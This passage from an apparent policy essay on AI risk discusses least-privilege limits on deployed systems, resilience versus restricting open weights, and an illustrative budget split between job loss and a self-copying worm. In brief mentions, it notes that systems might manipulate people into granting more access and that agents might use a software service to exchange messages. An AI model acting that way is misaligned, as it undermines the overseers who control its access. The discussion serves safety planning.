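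Societies may also adapt too slowly. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeated cycle in which a society identifies a risk, chooses a response, tries it and measures the result. They define resilience as the capacity to keep repeating this cycle. They note that societies took decades to act on the dangers of smoking, and they recommend that companies release powerful AI systems in stages to give others more time to adapt. This can help when a company hosts the model, but not when it has published the weights.

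### Limiting what a system can do

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) propose safeguards for the organisation that runs an AI system. They argue that researchers do not yet understand capabilities and propensities well enough to predict a loss of control from them. An organisation can more easily check three things outside the model.

- The deployment context is the system's intended use and the environment it works in. Stix and colleagues want organisations to identify high-stakes contexts, including infrastructure, military work and AI research, and to check whether one failure could cause others.
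- Affordances are the resources and opportunities that let a system affect the world, such as an internet connection. An organisation should ask whether the task needs each one and consider everything the system could do with it.
- Permissions are the authority to use those affordances. A system should have the minimum it needs for its task.

An insurer could apply this to a system that handles 1,000 claims a day. The system needs the claims records but not the open internet. It might be allowed to pay each claim of up to 500 once without approval, but have to refer larger claims to a clerk. If staff check the payments every evening, the system could wrongly pay out at most 500,000 before they notice. The insurer doesn't need to know whether an error came from misalignment or an ordinary fault.

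These limits suit adoption-dependent pathways because each adopter can apply them, and they also suit a developer's internal use. Before the July attack, when OpenAI's staff gave the agents a service for installing software, they could have considered whether the agents might use it to exchange messages, but they could not have listed flaws that nobody had found. Because limits can miss unknown flaws, they need to be combined with monitoring.

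Stix and colleagues also warn that future systems might manipulate people into granting more access, and that economic pressure will encourage organisations to grant it anyway. They expect society to eventually reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong. Their proposal does not help against criminals, who decide what their own agents may do, or against worms, which gain access without their victims' permission.

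### Resilience or restriction?

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm from AI and recover from it. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, which uses measures such as licences, export controls and bans on open weights to limit who can obtain powerful AI.

Bernardi and colleagues argue that limits on who can develop capable AI models are very hard to enforce, because many organisations already know how to build them, criminals can ignore licensing rules, and training keeps getting cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. If costs always fell that fast, a model that only a few companies could afford to train today, at $100 million, would cost $1 million in four years, and thousands of companies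 could afford it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think restriction would create new dangers. If a few companies supplied everyone, a flaw in one model could affect a great many products, and fewer researchers could study the models closely. Defenders would lose access too. Hugging Face's reliance on an open-weight model during the July attack supports this point.

The best argument for restricting a model is that a government can lift the restriction if the model turns out to be harmless, but nobody can recall published weights that turn out to be dangerous. Restriction also needs fewer people to cooperate. A handful of companies can withhold a model, while downstream defence may require millions of owners to repair their machines, and many take weeks or never do it. If the first serious failure could be a catastrophe, society might have no chance to learn from it.

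Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this argument, conceding that open releases and wide access would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They call this tension "inescapable" and recommend pursuing such policies cautiously and being ready to change course. This advice is reasonable for competition policy or public funding, which a government can change later, but less convincing for open weights.

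Supporters of resilience can reply that one country's restrictions don't bind the rest. Chinese companies published the Qwen and GLM models used in the worm experiments. If the United States banned its own companies from publishing weights, criminals could still download the Chinese models, while American defenders would have fewer models to choose from. Restriction can also fail suddenly if someone steals and publishes a restricted model's weights, and a society that had relied on secrecy would be unprepared.

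Restriction is therefore most useful for gaining time, and its value depends on what defenders can finish in that time. In Commey's illustrative model, withholding weights delays sophisticated adversaries by about a year. That is long enough to patch most computers if their owners make the effort, but not to complete a four-year switch to new encryption. If defenders do nothing during the delay, restriction only postpones the harm.

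The case for restriction also varies by pathway. It is strongest when the first person to misuse a model could do nearly all the damage, or when a harm would spread by itself. It is weaker for fraud, where many criminals each do limited harm and banks and email providers can block much of it. For gradual disempowerment, restriction could make matters worse by leaving only a few companies and governments with the most powerful AI.

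Both sides could now support early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to help however AI develops. These measures would also make restriction work better, because a government has to know that a model is dangerous before restricting it.

### One budget, two threats

Suppose a regulator has 100 million to spend on two threats, the loss of junior jobs and a self-copying worm. The regulator can choose between two safeguards, whose costs are made up for this example.

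The first safeguard is reviewing employers' plans to adopt AI, which delays some of them. Every 10,000 spent on reviews saves one junior post for a year. The second is repairing the million computers vulnerable to the worm, which costs 100 per machine. As earlier, the worm copies itself at a rate of 0.5 a day and defenders remove it at 0.15 a day, so without repairs it levels off at 70% of the machines. Each infected machine costs its owner 1,000.

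| Spending | Junior posts saved | Machines infected | Damage from the worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million on reviews | 10,000 | 700,000 | 700 million |
| 100 million on repairs | 0 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 50 million on each | 5,000 | 200,000 | 200 million |
| 25 million on reviews, 75 million on repairs | 2,500 | Almost none | Almost none |

If the regulator treats both threats as "AI risk" and reviews every organisation that wants to buy AI, it does nothing to stop the worm, because the worm's author never asks for a review and most owners of infected machines may not be buying AI. Compared with the last row, the regulator saves 7,500 more posts but allows 700 million in damage. Each extra post therefore costs society about 93,000 in worm damage, on top of the 10,000 for the review.

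Spending everything on repairs is wasteful too. Once owners have repaired more than 70% of the machines, the worm cannot keep growing, so the last 25 million prevents almost no further damage. The regulator would have saved 2,500 posts by spending that money on reviews.

The best division of the budget depends on how likely someone is to release the worm. If the chance is one in ten, the expected damage is 70 million, slightly less than the 75 million needed to prevent an outbreak. The regulator might then reasonably spend less on the worm and more on jobs. But any money it does spend on the worm should still go to repairs, because reviews would not prevent any infections.

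Neither safeguard lasts. The reviews save posts for only a year, and people keep finding new flaws in repaired machines. If new flaws made 5% of the repaired machines vulnerable again each month, the repaired share would fall from 75% to below 70% within two months, and the worm could spread again. Keeping it at 75% would cost 3.75 million a month, or 45 million a year. Requiring manufacturers to update their devices automatically could be much cheaper, since a few hundred companies would do the work instead of a million owners.
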